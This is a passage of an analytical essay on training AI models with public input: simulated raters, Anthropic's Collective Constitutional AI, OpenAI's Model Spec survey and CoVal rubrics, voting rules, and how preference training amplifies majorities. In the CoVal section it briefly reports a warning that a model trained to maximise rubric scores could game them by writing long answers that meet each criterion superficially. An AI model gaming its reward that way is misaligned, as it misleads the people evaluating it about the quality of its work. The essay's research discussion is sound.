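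That result supports their view that political content triggers the reversal. But an article about pasta also moved the simulated voters more than three times as far as a weekend of deliberation moved real ones, so much of the measured change may be a response to having any extra text in the prompt. The comparison between simulated and real voters is also uneven, because the models only read the briefing, while the real participants also talked to each other and questioned experts. When Wali and Tayyab added a discussion among agents, GPT-5.1 came closer to the human result, but Gemini's overstatement rose to 18 times the human change.

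Both papers tested models that developers have since replaced, so newer ones may make different mistakes. But the errors varied so much between models that a developer can't assume its own model will be accurate. Simulating more people won't help, because it makes the estimate more precise without correcting the model's errors. With 10,000 simulated raters, the margin of error on an even split is about 1 percentage point, but some sets of agents in the simulation of South Korea's nuclear debate missed the real level of support by far more than that.

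For training data, the lack of diversity may be worse than an error in the average. If simulated raters are too alike, the 20 who want direct answers may fall below the threshold for a principle of their own, and a proportional voting rule can't protect people whose views are missing from the votes. Wali and Tayyab also warn that stereotypes in synthetic data could be self-perpetuating, since models trained on the data may produce more stereotyped data.

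They recommend running a small deliberative poll with people first and checking that the simulation reproduces the changes in opinion. That is sensible, but it removes much of the saving, because the developer still has to recruit and convene people for each new subject. Simulated raters are more useful for rehearsal, such as finding ambiguous principles or confusing parts of a briefing before 100 people meet for a weekend. The developer can do that without adding any simulated judgements to the training data.

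## What has happened when public input was used to train or specify models?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both used public input to write or revise the principles behind their models, but the people they consulted did not talk to each other. Other projects had people discuss the questions first, but their results are much harder to trace to a model.

### Collective Constitutional AI

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the clearest case of public input shaping a model. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 US adults to write and vote on rules for a chatbot. The sample matched the population on age, gender, income and geography, but not on race, which the recruitment company didn't track. The researchers also screened out people who had never come across generative AI, because a pilot without this filter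 had produced poor data.

Participants used a modified version of Polis, an online voting tool. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, mostly written by other participants, and could add their own after 30 votes. There were no small-group discussions, briefings or expert sessions, although Huang and colleagues describe Polis as a platform for online deliberation.

The participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers had supplied 21 examples to start the process, seven of them based on ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution. They removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They also rejected some requests that a constitution can't fulfil, such as asking the AI to report illegal activity.

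### How Polis chose the statements

Polis places participants on a two-dimensional map so that people who vote alike are close together, and then divides the map into opinion groups. In this case it found two, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers ranked each statement s by its group-aware consensus (GAC), which multiplies together the estimated chances that a random member of each group g agrees with it:

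$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Suppose Polis divides our 100 raters into the 80 who want balance and the 20 who want direct answers.

| Statement | Support among the 80 | Support among the 20 | Overall support | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never give an opinion | 95% | 10% | 78% | 0.10 |
| Say which claims are disputed | 90% | 85% | 89% | 0.77 |
| Always give a verdict | 5% | 95% | 23% | 0.05 |

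The cut-off in the real exercise was 0.723, so only the second statement would have made it into the constitution. With two groups, a statement needs at least 72.3% support in each, so either group can block it. GAC also doesn't guarantee either group any principles of its own, so the resulting constitution may contain little guidance on the questions that divide them most. PAV, by contrast, would give the group of 80 four principles of its own and the group of 20 one.

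The veto protects only the groups that the software finds. If some other disagreement determined the split, the 20 might be scattered across both groups and unable to block anything. The number of groups also affects whether a statement meets the cut-off. A statement with 90% support in every group scores 0.81 if there are two groups but only 0.59 if there are five.

Chance probably also affected which statements were included. On average, each of the 275 statements received at most about 140 votes, perhaps 50 of them from the smaller group. That group's measured support could easily be 10 percentage points too high or too low, enough to change whether a statement near the cut-off was included.

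Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. Their training method was more likely to work on a list of similar length. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for comparing answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This produced the 75-clause constitution that Sana and colleagues later used to test their models.

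Participants mostly agreed with each other. On the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

### What changed in the model?

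Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the standard constitution that Anthropic used for its Claude models. The training was otherwise the same. The two models did about equally well on a language-understanding test (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). People who chatted with both found them about equally helpful.

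The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a particularly large improvement on disability. It also answered some questions that the standard model refused. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why the scientific consensus is that the landing was real.

On political opinion surveys, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every American political group than the standard model's. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often. If so, its answers were less representative because it was doing what the public had asked for. A developer that measured representativeness by survey answers would have counted this as a failure.

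It isn't clear which model people preferred on safety, because the paper calls the score "harmlessness" in the text but "harmfulness" in the table. The difference was also barely significant. The two models were 22 points apart on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, which corresponds to one winning about 53% of comparisons.

It is also hard to say how much the public's involvement contributed to the lower bias scores. The constitutions differed in wording as well as content, since the public version was less repetitive and phrased more of its principles positively. A constitution written by Anthropic's staff might have worked as well if it had the same emphasis on fairness and accessibility. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how closely either model followed its principles, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

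*Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) cites this exercise as its example of public input at Anthropic and mentions no later one, but it is a short opinion piece rather than a full record of such projects.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is the Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI uses it as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that by February 2025 the company was running pilot studies on public input with around 1,000 people.

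OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a fuller attempt. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, reviewed 5 to 20 prompts each. They had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, explained their choices, rated ready-made criteria and could add their own. They did not read the Spec or discuss the prompts with anyone.

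To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Spec's text. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% is only indirect evidence that people agree with the Spec. The Spec leaves a lot to interpretation, and OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted it. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec. Asking participants to judge the Spec's rules directly would have helped to separate the two.

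OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model searched for patterns in the disagreements, generated new wording, and kept the changes that brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that people wanted the assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent in one conversation, but the automated method missed this preference. OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals. They didn't show participants the final versions, so nobody knows whether participants would have recognised their own views in them.

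OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI vendor's summary of the survey, describes the outcome of three proposals. LLMBase gives the same account of the two that OpenAI did not adopt. The last column shows how the October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) treated each subject.

| Proposal | OpenAI's decision | Rule in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed on any topic or politician | Adopted | Allowed, if it doesn't exploit a particular group's characteristics |
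| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted, because of the risk of mass targeting | Still banned |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until OpenAI had done more work on safeguards | Still restricted, though OpenAI was exploring ways to allow it |

The adopted change clarified something the Spec already allowed. The other two would have changed the models' behaviour much more, and many participants supported them.

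### Would discussion have changed the answer?

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for rejecting the proposal on political content. Participants had judged one answer at a time, so they had no particular reason to consider what would happen if millions of people could request tailored propaganda. The October Spec gives an example in which a 41-year-old father says he plans to vote for Candidate X and asks the assistant to change his mind. The assistant should give general arguments for the other candidate without tailoring them to him. Otherwise, anyone could get propaganda aimed at a particular person by pretending to be that person.

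Many participants may not have thought of this. A briefing could have explained it briefly, and someone in a small group might have replied that a determined campaigner would find another tool. If support had fallen after this discussion, the public's considered judgement would have matched OpenAI's policy. If support had held up, OpenAI would have found it harder to attribute the result to a lack of context. OpenAI concludes that better methods would give people more context and more time to deliberate.

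### CoVal and the criteria nobody else saw

In January 2026 OpenAI released a dataset of the criteria from this survey. Participants rated six ready-made criteria per prompt from −10 (the answer should avoid this) to 10 (it should do this), and could write and rate their own (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, *CoVal*, 2026). After the team removed unusable items, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained.

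For a prompt asking whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, for example, people wanted the answer to include evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides. On average, they rejected the idea that it should take a clear, one-sided stance. Our 100 raters face a similar choice on immigration.

The dataset comes in two versions. The full one keeps all the usable criteria, including contradictory ones. The core one has up to four highly rated and compatible criteria per prompt, which a language model helped to select and rewrite. To score an answer with the full version, Hitzig and colleagues add up a contribution from each criterion it meets and divide the total by the highest achievable score:

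$$\text{contribution} = \text{average rating} \times n^{1/4}$$

Here n is the number of people who rated the criterion. Participants didn't see the criteria that other participants wrote, so n is 1 for each of those. A criterion that its author rated 10 contributes 10 points, the same as a ready-made criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average. The full version therefore gives a lone rater considerable influence without any evidence of whether others agreed.

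Averaging can also hide a minority. If the 80 rate the criterion "gives a verdict" at −6 and the 20 rate it at 9, the average is −3, which looks like mild opposition from everyone. The core version goes further by selecting the highest-rated criteria, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects "the biases of dominant perspectives" among participants.

Even the core criteria can conflict. For a parent who wanted help talking to a child about the family's "beliefs on being gay", one criterion is that the assistant should not express personal opinions, while another is that it should affirm that same-sex relationships are morally legitimate. A group discussing both criteria might have noticed the conflict and could have decided which mattered more.

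A second round in which people rated each other's written criteria would have been a simple improvement. It would have shown which criteria had wide support before the team decided what to keep. Polis participants rated each other's statements in this way, and it requires no meetings.

### How well do the criteria predict people's choices?

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on 140 of the prompts with 982 people, including 297 new participants. Each person ranked three answers to a prompt: the original study's favourite, a version that a model had rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and one it had rewritten to be generally clearer and more helpful.

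When two answers had different scores, people preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the crowd's overall ranking better, ordering 75% of pairs correctly with the full version and 76% with the core. Individual choices are harder to predict because people disagree. If 60 of our 100 raters prefer the balanced answer and it has the higher score, the score correctly predicts the crowd's preference but the preferences of only 60 raters.

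The 75% may be somewhat inflated, because the team had rewritten one of the three answers to meet the criteria. On the original study's four answers per prompt, the corresponding figures were 61% for the full version and 58% for the core. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of answers differed too much for a simple comparison. Still, the criteria may not rank the answers of a developer's own model as accurately.

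Hitzig and colleagues used CoVal to score five models from the GPT-5 family but did not report training a model on it. The reasoning versions scored higher than the ordinary chat versions, and an internal version that complied with more harmful requests scored lowest. Hitzig and colleagues warn that a model trained to maximise the score could learn to write long answers that meet each criterion superficially. CoVal is therefore evidence that a company can collect rubrics from the public and use them to measure its models, but it doesn't show how training on those rubrics would affect a model.

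### Projects that began with discussion

Google DeepMind's STELA study included moderated discussion, but it produced rules for a chatbot, not a trained model. A model trained on those rules would depend on how well the researchers who wrote them had interpreted what participants said. Because the sample was small, the study is better evidence of concerns a developer might miss than of what the public wants.

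OpenAI paid for a larger set of experiments in 2023, when it chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to develop democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. In OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024), a recorded talk, Teddy Lee of OpenAI and Kevin Feng of the University of Washington describe several of them:

- Deliberation at Scale, a Dutch team, built a platform on which AI supports people's discussions.
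- Collective Dialogues, whose members included Andrew Konya, looked for policies with support across different subgroups.
- Democratic Fine-Tuning asked people about the values behind their opinions and mapped how those values relate to each other. A developer could then train a model on the map.
- Feng's team collected example requests and had experts judge them, to work out what general principles mean in practice.

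Feng gives the example of the principle that a model should "consider both sides" of political issues, which helps little when a Canadian asks how the Green Party's climate policy compares with those of three other parties. Our 100 raters could have the same problem with immigration, where "each side" might mean two parties, or it might mean employers, unions, recent immigrants and people waiting for visas.

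Lee said in April 2024 that OpenAI was incorporating several of these prototypes into how it develops and releases models. Lee didn't name a particular prototype or model, so the statement is weak evidence that any of the discussions affected training. The collective alignment team that grew out of the grants later ran the Model Spec survey and CoVal, in which people worked alone. Like Feng's project, CoVal starts from concrete prompts, but it has no equivalent of the Dutch team's discussions.

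We can only guess why OpenAI's later studies left out discussion. Surveys are cheaper, and they produce many separate rankings that software can easily process. OpenAI had nearly 1,000 prompts, and a weekend of deliberation on even 20 would have been a major undertaking.

### What did companies do with forum results?

Meta's forums gave people much more opportunity to deliberate than Anthropic's and OpenAI's projects did, but the forums' effect on products is harder to see. For the 2025 forum on AI agents, Meta lists what participants wanted, such as being told when they are dealing with an agent. It describes the results as a way for companies to understand what people expect, and hopes the forum can be a blueprint for further discussion. It doesn't name a product, policy or model that changed as a result, at Meta or the other companies involved.

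The forum may still have influenced decisions inside these companies, but outsiders can't check this without a record that links each finding to a decision. The influence of OpenAI's survey is easier to check because the company published its data and explained why it had rejected some popular proposals, so readers can dispute its reasons.

### Whose agenda is it?

*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) notes that large technology companies funded many of the projects that use language models to support democratic decisions. One criticism of such projects is that the company chooses the questions and does not have to act on the answers.

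Both parts of this criticism are partly right. The 2025 forum's guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Both questions presuppose that companies will build agents. Participants who thought companies should wait could say so in the discussion, but they weren't asked about it. OpenAI likewise chose the prompts for its survey. Anthropic's exercise was more open because participants wrote most of the statements, although the researchers decided which ones were suitable.

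None of these exercises gave participants the final say over a company's products. OpenAI's internal reviewers could reject any proposal, and the company said it was less likely to adopt changes to the rules highest in the Spec's hierarchy. There may be good safety reasons for this, but it means participants had the least influence over the most important rules. In Coyne's terms, participants supplied evidence to the company but had no authority over it.

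Siu, whose lab at Stanford runs Meta's forums, replies that a few employees usually make these decisions behind closed doors, and that deliberation at least gives them informed views from outside the company. She also concedes that "voluntary experiments aren't enough", and wants policymakers to create institutions that encourage companies to use deliberation. OpenAI was more modest when it announced its 2023 grants, describing its efforts as "complements rather than substitutes" for government regulation, according to Democracy Technologies' *Open AI’s grant for deliberative processes*.

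Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, see Anthropic's exercise and Meta's forums as promising initial steps. Several of them have worked on tools for public input, so they are sympathetic to the idea. I think their description is fair, as long as nobody presents a first step as a democratic decision. Siu is right that informed advice is better than none, but that does not answer the complaint that a company can ignore it.

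Larger consultations might not solve this problem. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes a global consultation through the main AI platforms, because they already reach hundreds of millions of people. That would include far more people, but the companies would control both the products under discussion and the platforms where people give their views.

A developer that wanted to answer its critics could give up some control before the event. It could announce which parts of its specification are open to change, and let an outside body choose the questions and brief the 100 raters. It could also promise either to adopt any proposal with, say, 70% support after deliberation or to publish its reasons for refusing within three months. The developer would still make the final decision, but outsiders could see when it had rejected a proposal that the raters supported.

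## Do the committee voting results carry over to model training?

In the simulation by Mehra and colleagues, 100 voters chose five winners from a list of 50 candidates. A developer that asks 100 raters to pick five principles from 50 drafts is doing almost the same thing, so the results could reasonably apply there. They apply much less well when raters compare answers, because training can then remove most of the benefit of a better discussion.

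### Where the fit is close

| | Writing a constitution | Writing a rubric | Comparing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | All the raters | The raters who saw the prompt | The raters who saw the pair |
| Candidates | Draft principles | Draft criteria for one prompt | Any answer the model could give |
| Winners | The principles on the final list | The criteria that set the reward | The mix of answers the model gives after training |

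Constitutions and rubrics resemble a committee because several winning criteria can apply at once. For example, a single answer can present both sides of the immigration debate and name the source of its figures. If the minority gets one criterion on the list, training the model harder makes the model more likely to meet that criterion along with the rest.

The core version of OpenAI's CoVal dataset keeps up to four of the highest-rated compatible criteria for each prompt. Hitzig and colleagues report that about 95% of prompts have four. In the full version, each prompt has an average of 15.4 criteria, from about 17 people.

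Suppose 12 of 17 raters want balance and rate four criteria at 8, while the other five want direct answers and rate four different criteria at 9. Everyone rates the other group's criteria at 0. The balance criteria average 5.6 and the directness criteria 2.6, so the balance criteria fill all four places, as they would under approval voting (AV). Proportional approval voting (PAV) would give the group of five one place, because five of 17 people is enough to claim one place in four.

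Discussion before the rating might help the five, but OpenAI could also apply PAV to its existing ratings by treating a high rating as an approval. That would work only for the ready-made criteria, because participants didn't rate each other's criteria.

CoVal's core criteria also can't repeat each other, which stops a majority from filling the list with four versions of one idea. But they must be compatible, which can exclude a minority under any voting rule. For example, the core list for a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal leaves out both the criterion to include relevant Islamic context and the criterion to avoid religious commentary unless the user requested it.

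Discussion could help here in a way the simulation can't show, because the simulated agents chose from a fixed list, whereas people can reword a criterion until both sides can accept it. For example, "gives a verdict" contradicts "states no view of its own", but "gives a verdict only if the user asks" might satisfy most people on both sides.

### What training does to an 80–20 split

When raters compare two answers, the model can only give one of them more often by giving the other less often. Proportional voting rules don't help, because proportional approval voting is identical to ordinary approval voting when there is only one winner.

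Suppose 80 of the 100 raters prefer the balanced answer and 20 prefer the verdict. The Bradley-Terry reward gap that reproduces this split is ln(80/20) = ln 4, or about 1.39. In the idealised training that Halpern and colleagues describe in their survey, each answer's starting probability grows in proportion to $e^{\beta r}$, where r is its reward and β, as before, is how hard training pushes. If the model began by giving both answers equally often, it ends up with

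$$\frac{P(\text{balance})}{P(\text{verdict})} = e^{\beta \ln 4} = 4^{\beta}$$

With β at 10, the odds are about a million to one. (Some papers use β for the penalty on drifting from the starting model. That penalty is the inverse of β here, so it would be 0.1.)

Suppose deliberation persuades 20 people in the majority to switch sides, making the split 60–40. At the same β, the model still gives the majority's answer 98% of the time, as in the earlier 60–40 example. The table shows how often it gives the minority's answer.

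| Split among raters | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–20 | 20% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 70–30 | 30% | 1.4% | 0.02% |
| 60–40 | 40% | 12% | 1.7% |
| 55–45 | 45% | 27% | 12% |

Users would barely notice if deliberation doubled the minority's support from 20% to 40%, even though that would count as a great success for any deliberative format. With β at 10, the model gives the minority's verdict a fifth of the time only if the raters split about 53.5% to 46.5%.

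Close splits have the opposite problem, because near 50–50 a one-point change in the raters' split changes how often the model gives a verdict by about ten points. Two random panels of 100 from an evenly divided public could easily split 55–45 in opposite directions. A model trained on one panel would then give the verdict 88% of the time, compared with 12% for a model trained on the other. On such questions, the choice of format could matter a lot, but so could chance differences in who is on the panel.

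These figures are for a single prompt and an idealised training run, and they also depend on the starting model. If that model gave the balanced answer only 1% of the time, a 60–40 majority with β at 10 would raise that to 37%. Still, the general pattern is well established. Training amplifies majority views and makes the model's answers less varied, which Halpern and colleagues call preference collapse in their survey.

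Some developers lose the difference before training by merging judgements into a majority label or discarding contested items. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a dataset with three to five independent judgements per item. Its creators release the items with large disagreements but leave them out of reward model training because they suspect the task was too subjective or raters missed something. With such a filter, the most contested items affect the model only if discussion first brings the raters closer together.

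### Can training keep the disagreement?

The simplest way to keep an 80–20 split is to set β near 1. The model then reproduces the raters' split if it began by giving both answers equally often. But this also weakens everything else the model learns from comparisons. An answer that 95 of 100 raters rejected in favour of another would still appear 5% of the time.

Nash learning from human feedback, another method in Halpern and colleagues' survey, drops the single reward score and trains the model to produce answers that people prefer to those of any rival model. But if one answer beats every other by majority vote, even with only 51%, the ideal model without a penalty gives that answer every time. So this method doesn't protect the 20 either.

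*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) takes a more promising approach. It trains several reward models so that the share of them that score an answer higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. With our 100 raters, four of five equally weighted reward models might score balance higher, and the fifth the verdict. The developer trains a separate version of the assistant on each reward model and picks a version at random for every request. The verdict still appears a fifth of the time, however strongly the developer optimises each version for its own reward.

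The number of reward models needed provably depends only on how much error the developer will tolerate, not on the number of raters. The intuition comes from polling, where k people chosen at random reproduce the population's split with an average squared error of at most 1/(4k), however large the population is. With 25 people, the typical error is 10 percentage points or less.

Finding a perfect set of reward models is computationally hard even for a single prompt, so the method adds models one at a time, training each to correct the remaining error. In tests on four datasets in which several judges had rated each pair, two to four reward models in many cases matched the recorded splits among judges better than any single model that picks a winner could. The improvement tapered off at about six models.

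That benchmark is fairly easy to beat, because a model that always picks a winner can't represent an 80–20 split. The experiment also stopped before the last stage of training. The researchers had the reward models rank sampled answers to check that the models' preferences differed, but they did not train a separate assistant with each one. The study therefore doesn't show whether the finished assistants would preserve the split.

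The method requires several judgements of every pair, but not the raters' identities. If the true split is 60–40, the recorded share is typically off by about 24 percentage points with four raters and about 5 with 100. A panel in which everyone judges the same small set of pairs would therefore suit this method much better than ordinary preference data does.

Halpern and colleagues doubt that an assistant should match the raters' split on highly contested questions, where a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer. I agree that it would be strange for an assistant to give a random one in five users a verdict on immigration. Letting users choose a version of the assistant would give the minority what they want without imposing it on the majority. The developer would still have to choose which few versions to offer, which is again a committee election. The representation ratio would be a natural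 measure of success, because each user needs only one acceptable version.

### Does discussion make the data better or just more alike?

In the simulation, the formats with the best scores also reduced disagreement between voters the most. This may help when training a single reward model, because raters who agree more after discussion might produce cleaner data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that, in early experiments, reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant features, such as text formatting.

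The same report describes another way to avoid conflicting data: recording what each preference depends on. The 80 might prefer a balanced answer for a user who wants to learn about immigration, while the 20 might prefer a verdict for a user who has asked for one. These preferences conflict only if the developer leaves out the condition. Discussion is a good way to discover such conditions, and recording them would make the data more consistent without asking anyone to give up their preference.

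When a method preserves disagreement, it matters whether people really disagree or just answer inconsistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 10 people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when their first preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight.

Suppose every rater has a stable preference but records the wrong answer at random a fifth of the time. The chance of giving the same answer twice is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, which matches the observed rate. If 100 such raters all had the same preference, they would still record about an 80–20 split, and a set of calibrated reward models would give a fifth of its weight to a preference that none of them held.

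The sample is tiny, and real inconsistency is unlikely to be this uniform. Still, while Xu and colleagues warn against treating disagreement as error, some errors also look like disagreement. Discussion could help people form firmer views, so that any remaining disagreement is worth preserving. It could also do harm if the 20 give way because they are outnumbered, since the training method would then preserve an agreement they don't really share.

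Asking people again later would help here too, especially with a comparison group that had no discussion. If the judgements of the people who talked have become more alike but are no more consistent over time than the comparison group's, conformity is the likelier explanation. The developer could also train one set of reward models on the judgements from before the discussion and another on those from after it, to see how much of the original disagreement had disappeared.

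### How far can 36 discussions go?

A group that deliberates for 12 hours over a weekend, at 20 minutes per question, covers 36 questions. People working alone each get through a similar number, but they don't all need to judge the same ones. Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people, or 25 each. The panel of 145 PRISM raters had talked to the chatbots about different things, so together they supplied 5,737 pairs, about 40 each.

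If ten tables each discussed 36 different questions, they would cover 360 over the weekend. But only ten people would discuss each question, and a persuasive speaker could sway most of them. If every table discussed the same 36 questions, the developer would learn much more about each one but nothing about the rest.

A reward model can score any answer, although it has learned from comparatively little human feedback (*AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, 2025). According to Halpern and colleagues' survey, it has to generalise to new answers, new prompts and people who weren't consulted. The simulation doesn't require this generalisation, because every voter has an opinion on all 50 candidates and the election is over once they have voted.

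Ordinary training data may also outweigh the weekend's judgements. Suppose thousands of ordinary comparisons favour longer answers, but all 100 raters prefer a short answer on immigration to a long one. A reward model that uses the same parameters for every prompt may still give the long answer a higher score, because learning the exception would make it fit the other comparisons less well. The survey presents a proof that simple reward models can contradict a unanimous preference in this way even when the data are complete, and cites later work that extends the result to more complex models.

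One response is to discuss principles, since one principle can apply to thousands of prompts. Another is to use the weekend to prepare the 100 raters, who could then each judge 50 pairs alone. This would produce 5,000 comparisons, nearly as many as the PRISM panel supplied.

The second plan works only if discussing 36 questions changes how people judge other questions. The New Haven deliberative poll gives some reason to doubt this, because at least part of its effect was specific to the topic discussed. The effect of discussing one immigration question might still carry over to other political questions, even if it doesn't help people judge a poem. The developer could check by including some prompts that are similar to the discussed ones and some that are very different.

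### When the list of answers isn't fixed

In Mehra and colleagues' paper, all voters see the same 50 distinct candidates. In training, a language model usually writes the answers, and it may write the same one several times in slightly different words. This repetition can change which answer gets the highest reward even if nobody's preferences change.

In the earlier example with three answers, balance got the highest reward because it won 70% of its comparisons on average and the verdict only 60%. Now suppose the model writes four versions of the verdict, and raters are evenly divided between any two of them. Each version then wins 54% of its comparisons on average, while balance wins only 52%. The verdict now gets the highest reward because the model happened to repeat it.

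Halpern and colleagues' survey describes a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates. The developer must first decide which answers count as near-duplicates, and the raters might disagree. For example, they might differ on whether a cautious verdict is meaningfully different from a blunt one.

Raters may also miss good answers that aren't on the list. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that maps the decisions behind possible answers to an open-ended question. For the immigration question, these decisions might include whether the user wants facts or a recommendation, and whose interests count. Some participants wrote instructions for how an assistant should answer a controversial or risky request, first after comparing four sample answers and again after exploring a map like this. They said the map helped them see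 what an answer depended on.

The study had only 15 participants across three subjects, and everyone used the ordinary method first, so some of the benefit may come from trying a second time. Still, a map like this could be a better agenda for a small group than four finished answers. Deliberation may be most valuable when people are deciding which answers to compare, a stage that a simulation with a fixed list of answers leaves out.

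### An experiment that would settle more of this

No published study appears to have compared models trained on the results of different deliberative formats. Sana and colleagues came closest by training models on judgements from differently selected raters, but those raters never talked to each other. The evidence on formats comes from simulated agents or from people whose judgements were not used to train a model.

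A direct test would recruit one pool of people by sortition and assign them at random to five groups. Everyone would commit to the full weekend before learning their group, so that the longer formats didn't attract a different kind of person. All participants would judge pairs of answers privately before and after their group's format.

| Group | Between the two sets of judgements | Main comparison |
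|---|---|---|
| No discussion | Nothing related to the topic | Shows how much people change anyway |
| Information only | A briefing and recorded answers from experts | With no discussion: the effect of information |
| One mixed round | The same information and one small-group session | With information only: the effect of talking |
| Several rounds, fixed groups | The same information and five sessions with the same people | With one mixed round: the effect of more talk |
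| Several rounds, reshuffled groups | The same information and five sessions with new people each time | With fixed groups: the effect of new company |

Each person might judge 50 pairs each time. Twenty would be the same for everyone, including some on the topics under discussion. The other 30 would come from a pool of about 2,000 on many subjects, to show whether the effect of discussion carries over to other subjects. The developer would then train one model per group, with the same starting point, number of judgements and settings.

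The developer needs to train at least one model per group, but with only one, a single unusual panel could decide the result. Sana and colleagues suggest averaging over several independently drawn panels. The developer could also check the result without recruiting more panels, by retraining each model several times on the judgements from a random half of the tables. Models should also be trained on the first judgements, to see whether the groups already differed by chance.

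The experiment would need roughly 2,800 people, nearly twice the attendance at Meta's 2023 forum. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups on an evenly divided question requires about 390 independent raters in each. The three discussion groups would each need about 1.7 times as many, assuming tables of eight and the same correlation of 0.1 as earlier. Averaging over many questions and adjusting for people's first judgements would reduce the total somewhat.

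A fresh sample of the public would then compare the models' answers to new prompts without knowing which model wrote them. Half should judge straight away and half after reading the briefing, because a test with only the first half would favour models that match uninformed opinion, and one with only the second half would favour models trained on judgements from people who had read the same briefing.

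An overall win rate could hide what happened to the minority, so the evaluation should include two measures that Xu and colleagues suggest for future work:

- Pluralism fidelity: how closely the spread of a model's answers matches the spread of people's. If the public splits 60–40 and the model gives the majority's answer 98% of the time, the gap is 38 points.
- Minority regret: how much worse the shared model serves a minority than a model trained for that minority would. If the minority rates its own model's answers at 8 out of 10 and the shared model's at 5, the regret is 3.

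| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Judgements change equally in all five groups | Neither information nor discussion has a detectable effect |
| Judgements differ between groups, but the models don't | Training removes the difference, so the developer should change the training method first |
| Information only does as well as any discussion | Sending a briefing to people who work alone |
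| One mixed round beats information only, and more rounds add nothing | A single short discussion |
| Both longer formats beat one round by the same amount | More discussion, without changing groups |
| Reshuffled groups beat fixed ones | The design that did well in the simulation |
| Discussion raises the win rate but also minority regret | The worry that agreement comes at the minority's expense |

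The second result in the table, in which the five models behave alike, would be the easiest to misread. A developer might conclude that deliberation is a waste of money, even if the models were alike only because a high β had turned every modest majority into near-certainty. The team could check for this by retraining on the same judgements with a lower β, and again with several calibrated reward models, which would need more computing but no more participants. If the differences between formats reappeared, the discussions had changed something that the original training method couldn't capture.
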